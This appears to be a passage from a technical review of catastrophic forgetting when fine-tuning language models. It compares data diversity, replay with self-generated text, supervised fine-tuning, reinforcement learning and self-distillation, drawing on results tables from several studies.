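These results favour variety, but each direction came with about 2,000 examples and every run lasted one epoch, so models trained on more directions also trained for longer. With a batch size of 256, 10 directions took about 78 steps and 132 took about 1,030. Stap and Monz found that stronger regularisation could not replace variety, but they did not train the 10-direction model for 1,030 steps. The starting model also often failed to follow the request at all, so the gains on the other languages reflect new learning spreading to related tasks more than old abilities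 surviving.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Expert Specialization*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, on maths and code, then repeated the run with more domains, up to six. The model averaged 62.4 on seven general benchmarks before fine-tuning, 61.7 after full fine-tuning on two domains, and 55.5 after full fine-tuning on six. They attribute the decline to conflicts between the updates from different domains.

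The damage is hard to attribute to the number of domains, though. Models fine-tuned on a single domain averaged 58.8, worse than the model fine-tuned on two. If each extra domain did more damage, the single-domain models should have scored higher. The choice of domains probably matters more. Maths and code came first, and the later additions included predicting legal judgments and translating from Cherokee, which the starting model did very badly. Li and colleagues also do not report holding the total amount of data fixed as they added domains.

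Their method gives some evidence that updates from different domains conflict. It tracks which experts (the sub-networks that a mixture-of-experts model switches between) each domain uses most, and lets each domain update mainly those. With all six domains, the general average stayed at 62.4, but it fell to 55.6 when they removed this part of the method. Restricting the updates also means each example changes fewer weights, so reduced conflict between domains may not be the only cause of the difference. The result does show that training on six domains need not damage general abilities.

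### What a narrow set teaches by accident

Narrow data causes problems because it lacks examples, and also because a model can learn something false from patterns in the examples that remain. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (Liu and Niehues, October 2025) found this by fine-tuning several models on translation between English and a few other languages, then testing translation directions that were absent from the data.

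One of the models was Llama 3 8B, trained with LoRA on 117,000 sentence pairs. Each pair matched English with Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian or Chinese. This table gives its scores on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality:

| Direction tested | Starting model | Fine-tuned, instructions in English | Fine-tuned, instructions in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data | 76.9 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
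| From a new language into English | 81.1 | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| From English into a new language | 71.8 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Between two trained languages, such as German to Czech | 63.8 | 57.2 | 70.9 |

The model improved on the new languages, Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian, although the training data contained none of them. It got worse only at new pairings of the languages it had trained on. Every German sentence in the training data was paired with an English translation, so the model could learn to produce English from German input regardless of the instruction. When Liu and Niehues asked for Czech instead, this shortcut conflicted with the model's earlier tendency to follow instructions. The share of these translations in the right language fell from 85.1% to 22.1%.

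Writing the fine-tuning instructions in the target language raised that share to 82.0%. The sentence pairs were the same, so the model did not need German-to-Czech examples to keep that ability. This is a case of a hidden capability, and a small change in the form of the data prevented the loss.

The way the data specify the task also mattered in a smaller model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights. Liu and Niehues fine-tuned one copy with ordinary instructions and another with a code for each language, as in older translation models. On translation into Indonesian, which was absent from the fine-tuning data, the copy with instructions averaged 65.3 and the copy with codes 60.9, compared with 64.0 for the starting model. The model had learned the word "Indonesian" before fine-tuning and could apply it to a new task, but fine-tuning never taught the second copy what the code for Indonesian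 meant.

Liu and Niehues also varied the amount of data. When they fine-tuned on Javanese, Malay and Tagalog paired with English, 12,000 sentences per pair had little effect on the other translation directions, 120,000 caused some forgetting, and 1.2 million caused severe forgetting. The range of languages stayed the same, so this is evidence about training intensity rather than dataset diversity. It does suggest that a shortcut in narrow data does more harm the longer a model trains on that data.

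### Variety in earlier training

The best-known evidence that varied earlier training protects a model is from 2023. Luo and colleagues put LLaMA-7B, a raw pretrained model from Meta, through the same five writing tasks as the BLOOMZ models. They did the same with Alpaca, which is LLaMA-7B after fine-tuning on 52,000 general instructions. They also compared BLOOMZ with BLOOM, the raw model it was built from:

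| Model | MMLU, before → after | Reading comprehension, before → after | Share of above-chance reading score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 37.3% → 24.1% | 41.4% → 27.6% | 84% |
| Alpaca-7B | 39.3% → 29.9% | 44.5% → 37.6% | 35% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 29.4% → 24.8% | 38.3% → 31.6% | 51% |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | 33.1% → 25.6% | 48.8% → 33.1% | 66% |

Alpaca kept far more of its capabilities than LLaMA after fine-tuning. Their starting scores were similar, so a difference in how far each could fall before reaching chance level can't explain the gap. Luo and colleagues conclude that general instruction tuning reduces forgetting during later fine-tuning.

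BLOOMZ shows the opposite pattern. It had also been trained on a wide range of tasks in many languages, yet it lost a larger share of its reading score than BLOOM did. Luo and colleagues attribute this to its higher starting score, but the gap remains after correcting for guessing. BLOOMZ still finished slightly ahead of BLOOM on both tests, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer BLOOM.

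Alpaca may have had an advantage that has little to do with variety. Every example in the five tasks used a template beginning "Below is an instruction that describes a task", the same wording used in Alpaca's own training. LLaMA had to learn to respond to this template as well as to do the new tasks, and much of its loss came during the first of the five. A fairer test would use a template Alpaca had never seen.

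In a related run, Luo and colleagues mixed 10,000 of Alpaca's general instructions into the five tasks. LLaMA's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.7% to about 30%, compared with 26.8% without the added instructions. The instructions were new to LLaMA, so adding them counts as increasing variety within the fine-tuning set. This is one of the few results in favour of variety, although the extra examples also gave the model practice at answering instructions in general.

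A developer who controls pretraining can go further and include the domain data in it. In 2026, researchers tested this on a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on 200 billion tokens. They took 300 million tokens of chemistry text, which developers would normally save for fine-tuning, and repeated it up to about 33 times, so that it made up as much as 5% of the pretraining data. They then fine-tuned the model on the same text as usual.

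After fine-tuning, the models whose pretraining data included the chemistry text had a lower loss on both chemistry and general web text than a model pretrained without it. Their losses on general text had been about the same before fine-tuning, so the difference arose during fine-tuning. A model that already predicts chemistry fairly well needs less training to reach its best performance on it, which leaves less opportunity for damage to its other capabilities.

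This suggests that early exposure to the target domain helps, but it provides little evidence about the effect of variety itself. When the researchers repeated much smaller collections of music notation throughout a long pretraining run, the models overfitted, and the benefit shrank or disappeared. Early exposure is also not an option for the many developers who fine-tune a model that somebody else pretrained.

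### Replay with stored data

Replaying real old data has worked much more consistently. *Forget About It* (2025) fine-tuned a model on maths and then on either code or law. The second round of training erased almost all the gains from the first. When 5% or 10% of the second round's data came from the maths set, the model still learned the new task and its maths performance stayed high. Bethune and colleagues found that even 1% of pretraining text in the fine-tuning data substantially reduced forgetting in small models.

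The old data is often hard to get. Companies that release a model's weights usually keep its training data private, and the data may be too large to store anyway. A developer can substitute another general dataset, but Thede and colleagues got mixed results when they did roughly that. Their general examples were new to the models, or at least not known to be in the models' training data.

### Replay written by the model

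A language model can produce text resembling its own training data, because predicting such text is what pretraining taught it to do. Marek and colleagues used this to do without stored data altogether. Their procedure has three steps:

1. They freeze a copy of the starting model.
2. They give the copy no prompt except a marker that opens a document, and let it write one token at a time, drawing each token according to the probabilities the model assigns. It stops at a fixed length.
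3. They fine-tune the original on the new task and on this text together.

The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

where λ sets how much the replay text counts. By default, each replay batch was a quarter of the size of the batch from the new task, to save computation.

For the models they pretrained themselves, the opening marker also identified the corpus. Without that information, a model fine-tuned on Spanish would have no indication that a test document was in English. It would predict Spanish at the start, and the resulting rise in loss on the opening words could be mistaken for forgetting English.

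The simplest test used the sequence of four tasks with digits on which a two-million-weight model had forgotten each task as it learned the next. Before each new task, Marek and colleagues froze the current model and had it write problems and answers from the tasks it already knew. When they mixed these into the training data, the forgetting disappeared. By the fourth task, the addition examples came from a model that had itself learned addition partly from generated examples, so errors could have built up from one round to the next. They did not over these four tasks, but the problems were very short and regular.

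Ordinary text is harder to imitate. To test replay with it, Marek and colleagues used the 205-million-parameter model and the mathematical web pages from their LoRA comparison. They tried two replay losses. The first is the usual next-token loss, which treats the replay text as more training data. The second is the KL divergence between the starting model's predictions and the new model's at each position in the replay text. With λ at 10, the KL loss led to the least forgetting, and text written by the model worked as well as real pretraining text. The next-token loss led to slightly more forgetting, but each was run only once, so the difference could be chance. Both did much better than fine-tuning without replay.

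Replay also reduces the need for a low learning rate. Without it, the small English models that learned Spanish at a high learning rate forgot much of their English. With replay text in every batch, Marek and colleagues could use a high learning rate and reach the same Spanish loss in much less time, while the models kept most of their English. However, replay could not add capacity to models that had none to spare.

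These experiments all used small models that had not been trained for conversation. The most realistic test instead used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Developers usually train chat models only on the answers, so they may be poor at generating users' questions. Nobody has a list of prompts that would draw out everything the model learned in training, either. Marek and colleagues gave it only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program.

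They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. As an alternative to the model's own text, they tried the public training data of OLMo 3, another model family. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge:

| Replay text | Loss on the replay text | Effect on forgetting |
|---|---|---|
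| None | None | Clear loss of accuracy |
| Written by the model | KL to the starting model | Almost no forgetting |
| From OLMo 3's data | KL to the starting model | Almost no forgetting |
| From OLMo 3's data | Next-token | More forgetting than with no replay |

### Why the same text can help or harm

The last two rows of the table use the same text and differ only in the loss. The next-token loss trains Llama to predict OLMo 3's data, a different corpus from the one it originally learned from. Marek and colleagues suggest that this amounts to giving the model a second new task on top of Verilog.

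Suppose that after a certain phrase the starting model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, but the two words are equally common there in OLMo 3's data. The next-token loss is lowest at 0.5 each, so training on it moves the model away from its old predictions even if fine-tuning on Verilog hasn't changed them. The KL loss is zero at 0.7 and 0.3, so it has no effect until fine-tuning shifts those probabilities, and then it pulls them back. It uses the text only as context for the model's predictions, so the word that actually comes next doesn't affect the target.

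The same point in general form explains why next-token training is safe on the model's own text. Let P be the starting model's distribution, Q the distribution of the replay text and π the model in training. The average next-token loss on the replay text is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[-\log \pi(x)\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi) + H(Q)$$

Training cannot change H(Q), the entropy of the replay text, so minimising this loss brings the model closer to Q, the distribution that produced the text. If the starting model generated the text, Q is the same as P, and the loss keeps the model close to its starting point. Text from another source pulls the model toward that source's distribution instead.

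The next-token loss is noisier than the KL loss, even on the model's own text. In the example, the frozen copy writes "cat" 70% of the time. Each "cat" raises the model's raw score for that word in proportion to 0.3, and each "dog" lowers it in proportion to 0.7. These changes cancel on average, but any single batch may contain too many of either word. The KL loss uses both probabilities at every position, so it doesn't change the scores of an unchanged model. Marek and colleagues attribute the better results of KL on self-written text to this difference in noise, together with their small replay batches.

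This may also explain why general instruction data helped so little in the experiments of Thede and colleagues. SFT trains the model to reproduce Tülu 3's answers, which are not what a Llama, Qwen or Gemma model would have written. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports a result that fits this explanation. It trained a model on mixtures of 17% medical and 83% general data, changing only the source of the general data. The mixture with the highest average on general benchmarks used data reconstructed to resemble the instructions and answers from the model's own earlier training. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison by Thede and colleagues with a KL loss on the general examples, which would test the explanation directly.

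The Verilog experiment measured forgetting only with three multiple-choice tests, which limits what it shows about chat models. Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning harms written answers far more than multiple-choice ones. The replay text in the Verilog experiment consisted of articles, stories and programs, with no user questions or requests that a model should refuse, so matching the starting model's predictions on it may do little to preserve refusals. A developer who wants to preserve them could have the frozen model answer ordinary and harmful prompts and replay the answers during fine-tuning, but the experiment did not test this.

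Of the three kinds of diversity, only replay has solid experimental support, provided the model is trained to reproduce its own old behaviour. The evidence for varied earlier training comes largely from LLaMA and Alpaca, and the BLOOMZ results contradict it. Variety within the fine-tuning set showed no general benefit in experiments that held the amount of training fixed. A narrow set is still worth checking for shortcuts like the one from German to English, because learning such a shortcut can make a model lose an ability even when the data cover everything the ability requires.

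## Objective type: imitation compared with reinforcement learning

In 2025, several groups reported that RL causes far less forgetting than SFT. RL trains a model on its own answers, while SFT usually trains it on answers from other sources. Replay also protects a model best when the model wrote the replay text itself, although RL trains only on answers to the target task.

### The comparisons

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on maths problems, chemistry questions or tool use. SFT and RL used the same prompts. The RL runs used GRPO without a KL penalty, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers measured retention as the average score on six benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and a coding test.

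The researchers tried many settings for each method so that a poorly chosen learning rate would not decide the result. Their published ranges allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for RL. For each method, they fitted a curve to the runs with the best retention at each level of target accuracy. Prior capabilities hardly changed along the RL curve. Along the SFT curve for chemistry and tool use, some prior capability remained at moderate target accuracy, but it fell quickly as accuracy approached its highest values. In maths, even a small gain in target accuracy came with a large loss of prior capabilities. The gap between the methods was similar for a 7-billion-weight model that controls a simulated robot arm. The researchers trained it to pick up a can, then tested it on opening and closing drawers.

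The maths result may overstate the difference. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length, and the runs lasted only one or two epochs. Ren and colleagues found that training on long reasoning can lower other scores sharply before they recover, so these runs may have ended too early to show the recovery.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two objectives on four chat models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. The target tasks were IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, they used answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama model and kept only the correct ones. They measured forgetting on the other two target tasks, a maths benchmark and two safety tests. This table gives the change on the target task, followed by the average change elsewhere, in percentage points.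 REINFORCE is an older and simpler RL algorithm that uses the raw reward in place of an advantage:

| Model and target task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
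| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

SFT learned more than GRPO on IFEval, but it forgot more in every row. The Countdown rows are the least fair to SFT because the released SFT answers contain no reasoning, so a model trained on them learns to answer immediately. Joshi and colleagues left this task out of their own comparison for that reason. The Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0% after RL. This drop looks more like a change in how the model answers than a loss of everything it knew.

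Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found the same pattern in a vision-language model. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven sets of questions about pictures, one after another. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it to 48.3%.

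But the SFT runs used a learning rate of 1e-5 and the RL runs used 1e-6, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. GRPO also learned much less than SFT on one task, answering questions about pathology images, with a score of 41.3% compared with 62.2%.

There is some evidence that SFT also changes a model's internal representations more than RL does. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how SFT and RL models with similar accuracy on the target task represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means that the representations relate to one another exactly as in the starting model, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56.

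Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that a 3-billion-weight Qwen model uses when answering science questions. About 52% of the heads the starting model used for this were still in use after SFT, and 68% after RL. The RL run began from the SFT model, so RL may have restored some of the heads that fell out of use during SFT. That would help developers who run SFT first and RL second, but the study covers only one model.

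### Which part of RL protects the model?

Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on answers sampled from the model as it learns, gives negative weight to wrong ones and usually includes a KL penalty. The penalty is probably not the main reason GRPO preserves capabilities better, since the RL runs in *RL's Razor* didn't use one and Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference in most of their settings.

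To separate the other two, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 3-billion-weight model on the chemistry questions with four objectives:

| | Trains on right answers only | Also trains against wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model in training writes the answers | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Other models write the answers | SFT | SimPO |

When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, REINFORCE amounts to sampling answers, discarding the wrong ones, taking an SFT step on the rest and sampling again. SimPO, a form of preference training, raises the probability of a right answer relative to a wrong one.

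REINFORCE had about the same tradeoff between learning and forgetting as GRPO, and SimPO about the same as SFT. Good retention therefore depended on on-policy data, and negative weights on wrong answers were neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The design is clean but covers only one task.

The REINFORCE results from Chen and colleagues are mostly consistent with this. Training with REINFORCE on MMLU and Countdown caused little or no forgetting, though the Llama model gained only 7.5 points on Countdown, so it had learned little that could cause forgetting. When trained on IFEval, the same model lost 7.7 points on other tasks, more than twice as many as with GRPO, for a slightly smaller gain. GRPO's advantage calculation may therefore help in some cases, even if it isn't the main protection against forgetting.

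Lai and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call selective updating. On this account, RL causes less forgetting because it makes fewer pointless changes to the model. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the sampled answers receive the same reward, whereas SFT pushes the model towards the example answer every time, even if the model can already solve the problem or is far from being able to.

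The other two groups dispute this account. Shenfeld and colleagues read it as a claim about learning from wrong answers, and Chen and colleagues read it as a claim about one way of calculating advantages. REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 uses neither wrong answers nor that calculation, yet training with it still preserved prior capabilities well, which is good evidence against both versions.

This is weaker evidence against selective updating in general, because REINFORCE also updates selectively. If a model always gets a prompt wrong, all the rewards are zero and the model doesn't change. If it always gets the prompt right, each sampled answer pushes the model towards that answer, but these pushes cancel on average, as they do when a model trains on its own replay text. Selective updating may be one of the ways on-policy data protect a model.

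Lai and colleagues' filtering experiment is inconclusive. They removed the prompts on which the model had no success before training, roughly half the data, and average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. If those prompts had only added noise, removing them should have reduced forgetting.

### Why a model's own answers might do less damage

Suppose a starting model answers a maths problem with "x = 12" 40% of the time and "The answer is 12" 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 50%. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the right ones gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that are always right, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model:

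$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = -\log \pi_0(S)$$

Here q is the rescaled distribution, π₀ is the starting model, and S is the set of right answers. Since the starting model was right half the time, the divergence is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. If every SFT example is "The answer is 12", a model that copies them perfectly is just as accurate, but its divergence is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats.

RL with a reward of 1 or 0 moves the model towards its own rescaled distribution, then samples again and repeats. According to their theorem, this process ends at

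$$\pi^{\dagger} = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where P* is the set of distributions that are always right and Π is the set that the model can represent. In words, RL finds the solution nearest to where it started, even without a KL penalty.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. It covers only a single choice from a finite set of answers. Π must be an exponential family, a class with a convenient geometry that neural networks generally lack, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. Π must also contain a solution that is always right, but this conflicts with the formal version's requirement that every model in Π give some probability to every answer, including wrong ones. Training can therefore at most approach the nearest solution without reaching it.

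The theorem also requires each update to fit the rescaled distribution exactly, or with errors that add up to a finite total. Ordinary RL takes small steps instead. If a model had one adjustable score per answer, each step would on average raise the score of a right answer in proportion to its current probability. In the example, "x = 12" would become more likely relative to "The answer is 12" and end with a probability above 0.8. Even if that probability reached 1, the divergence would be only 0.92 nats, far below 2.30. RL's tendency to stay close to the original model is therefore plausible even where the theorem doesn't strictly hold.

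The theorem also covers only prompts from the target task. A model fine-tuned on chemistry could stay close to its old chemistry answers while its French got worse. Experiments have to test whether closeness on the target task predicts retention elsewhere.

*RL's Razor* explains why RL might stay close to the original model, but a well-known property of KL divergence seems to imply that RL should forget more than SFT. SFT minimises KL(target ‖ model), which heavily penalises a model for missing any of the target answers, so the model is usually expected to spread out to cover them all. RL with a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising KL(model ‖ target), which lets the model concentrate on some good answers and abandon others.

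Chen and colleagues studied this puzzle in a simulation where an answer is a position on a number line. The ideal model is a mixture of two bell curves. One represents prior knowledge and is centred at −3, with 75% of the probability. The other represents the target task and is centred at 3.5, with the remaining 25%. They trained a model with each direction of KL until its overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then measured how much overlap with the old curve it had lost.

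When the model was a single bell curve that started near the old one, the SFT-like objective lost less of the overlap (0.64) than the RL-like objective (0.70), as is usually expected. A single curve can reach the new task only by moving away from the old one, but the SFT-like objective also stretched the curve, so it still covered more of the old one.

The result reversed when the model had two curves, an old one at −3.5 and a spare one at 0.5. The RL-like objective moved the spare curve to 3.5 and left the old one largely unchanged. The SFT-like objective stretched the spare curve and also took probability from the old one, losing 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model is more like the model with two curves because it can already produce many kinds of answer.

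The simulation used different learning rates for the two objectives, a problem that also affects the real experiments. In the two-curve comparison, the rate was 0.15 for the SFT-like objective and 0.01 for the RL-like one. At 0.01, the model trained with the SFT-like objective didn't learn the new task within the 1,000-step limit, and the researchers don't report a longer run. When they moved the new curve further from the spare one, the model trained with the RL-like objective also began to forget, so on-policy training may protect a model less when the target task is very unlike anything it can do.

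Theoretical work from October 2026 identifies ways SFT could do harm even when every example is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) studies a simple classifier in which several labels can have the same meaning, as "yes" and "correct" might. If the examples always use "yes", SFT also teaches a preference for that word, which can shift the boundary between positive and negative answers on earlier tasks. RL rewards both words equally, so it creates no such preference under exact updates from a symmetric start. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) models reasoning as a path through a graph and proves that SFT removes old correct paths that conflict with the new task but keeps the rest. Both results fit the experiments, but they come from settings much simpler than a real language model.

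### How fresh the answers must be

Generating new answers at every step takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tested versions that need less. In the simplest, which they call Self-SFT, the starting model generates five answers to each prompt before training begins. They keep the correct answers and run ordinary SFT on them for two epochs.

Training a model on its own earlier answers wasn't enough to prevent forgetting. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on MMLU, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks using its own earlier answers and 28.9 using answers from the 70-billion-parameter model. When it was trained on IFEval, it lost 6.9 points using its own answers and 26.2 using the larger model's, but only 1.6 with GRPO.

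Refreshing the answers worked much better. In Iterative-SFT, the current model writes new answers at the start of each epoch, and training again uses only the correct ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, Iterative-SFT matched or beat SFT's target accuracy on IFEval and MMLU, with little or no forgetting. A developer may therefore get most of the benefit of on-policy data by sampling once per epoch.

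The failure of Self-SFT is hard to reconcile with the explanation in *RL's Razor*. Keeping only the starting model's correct answers amounts to sampling from the always-correct distribution closest to that model. If only the distance to the target mattered, Self-SFT should have been one of the safest methods. It probably fails because it trains the model twice on the same few answers per prompt. At a high learning rate, the model may fit chance features of that sample, such as a phrase that happened to appear in four answers out of five. Freshly sampled answers have different chance features, which partly cancel out.

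SFT can also come close to RL when the answers come from a model other than the one being trained. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on answers that another copy of the model produced during a GRPO run. The resulting model learned slightly less and forgot slightly more than with GRPO. In *RL's Razor*, SFT on answers from a finished RL model matched RL's tradeoff between learning and forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy task, telling even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so they could calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. Imitation can therefore preserve prior capabilities very well if the training answers are close to what the model already predicts, but nobody can calculate the closest correct answers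 for a real language model.

Using the model's own answers can also improve replay. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the latest version of a model answer a small number of prompts from earlier tasks, keeps the answers that score well, and mixes them into the next round of SFT. The paper attributes the method's success to the on-policy data. But replaying the model's low-scoring answers did worse than replaying the original examples, so the quality of the answers matters too.

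### On-policy training from examples

RL needs a way to score answers, and many developers have only a set of good examples. A legal publisher might have thousands of well-written contract summaries and no program that can tell a good one from a bad one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed a way to learn from such examples on-policy, called self-distillation fine-tuning. It uses two copies of the same model:

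1. The student, which is the model in training, sees only the prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the prompt together with an expert's example answer. At each position in the student's text, it calculates the probability of every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The version used in the experiments has this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\right]$$

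Here ŷ is the student's answer, y* is the expert's example, and π_T is the teacher. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher slowly improves as well.

The method depends on a model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the training problems without an example and 100% with one. The teacher, which is the model with the example in its prompt, used the example to work out what to do but still responded much as the starting model would. Its divergence from the starting model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for the model trained with SFT.

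On chemistry, tool use and medical questions, models trained with self-distillation learned more than those trained with SFT and lost little of their prior capabilities, while the SFT models lost a great deal. Self-distillation also helped when the training examples lacked something the model already did well. The researchers fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model trained to reason at length, on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With self-distillation, responses averaged 4,180 tokens and accuracy rose to 43.7%.

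These gains could have come from the better teacher rather than from on-policy training. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore also trained students on fixed answers written by the teacher. On tool use, these students did better than those trained with ordinary SFT but worse than those trained with self-distillation. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) made a similar comparison on programming problems. Models trained with SFT on the teacher's successful answers learned less and forgot more than models trained on-policy. The teacher was the same in both cases, so this is some of the best evidence that on-policy data matter.

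Self-distillation did worse than SFT on chemistry with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was too poor at learning from examples in its prompt. It beat SFT by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 points at 14 billion. The method also had limited success in turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons first, because the teacher tends to answer in the model's existing style.

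The comparison with SFT had a more serious weakness, because the researchers chose each baseline's settings for the best score on the target task and only then looked at retention.

### Imitation with better settings

The experiments that Joshi and colleagues reran with gentler SFT settings in November 2026 were those of Chen and colleagues. This table compares the gentler runs with GRPO, again giving the change on the target task, followed by the average change elsewhere:

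| Model and target task | Retuned SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

The two methods are now about equal in the top row, which was the worst case for SFT in the original study. GRPO still does better elsewhere. It gained more on IFEval with the larger model for a similar loss, and it both gained more and lost less when the smaller model was trained on MMLU. But these differences are a few points, while the original study found differences of more than 20 points on the Llama models.

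The learning rate of the original SFT runs is uncertain. Chen and colleagues report 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the released training script uses 5 × 10⁻⁵. When Joshi and colleagues used the script's rate, the MMLU score fell by 33.0 points, close to the published drop of 38.5, so the script is probably more accurate than the paper.

Chen and colleagues reported that SFT at a low learning rate forgot less but couldn't reach the same target accuracy, even with ten epochs instead of two. The reruns show that a lower rate doesn't always reduce learning, since SFT at a fifth of the script's rate improved more on MMLU than SFT at the full rate.

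The two findings can be reconciled because the studies used different training data. Chen and colleagues tested Self-SFT, in which the model learns from its own earlier answers. Joshi and colleagues used answers from the 70-billion-parameter model, which include solutions to problems the starting model couldn't solve. Joshi and colleagues also cut the batch size from 128 to 16 for MMLU, which gives eight times as many steps per epoch. A low learning rate may fail with weak data and few steps but work with better data and more steps.

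Joshi and colleagues then compared SFT with self-distillation on Qwen2.5-7B. For each method, they chose the settings with the best sum of target gain and retention:

| Target task | SFT | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | +34.6 / −1.4 | +37.0 / −3.2 |
| Tool use | +28.5 / −2.8 | +28.5 / −2.1 |
| Bar exam | +23.3 / −9.9 | +26.7 / −5.4 |

On chemistry and tool use, SFT did about as well as on-policy self-distillation. On the bar exam, the model learned more with self-distillation than with SFT and forgot roughly half as much. About two fifths of the difference in forgetting came from maths, where the score fell from 72.3% to 52.9% with SFT but only to 70.0% with self-distillation. Both methods lowered the instruction-following score by about 23 points.

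The gap on the bar exam is larger when only a small loss is acceptable. With average forgetting limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5. Self-distillation also did better with 14 billion weights, gaining 24.6 points and losing 3.0, while SFT gained 19.9 and lost 5.3. SFT might still catch up with a low learning rate and many more steps.

On-policy training has a small advantage even on chemistry. When Joshi and colleagues chose the SFT settings for target accuracy alone, the accuracy gain rose to 36.8 points, almost the same as with self-distillation, but the loss in existing capabilities rose to 8.5 points, compared with 3.2 for self-distillation. SFT is competitive on chemistry if the developer accepts a target accuracy one or two points lower.

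This may also explain an apparent conflict with *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues had already taken retention into account, and their ranges of settings include the learning rate and batch size that worked for Joshi and colleagues on the same chemistry questions. They also repeated the SFT runs on models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights and still found that high accuracy required substantial forgetting. If forgetting rises steeply over the last few points of accuracy, one study may have emphasised results at the highest accuracy and the other results just below it. The training answers and some of the benchmarks may also have differed, and nobody has yet compared retuned SFT with GRPO on the models and tasks of *RL's Razor*.

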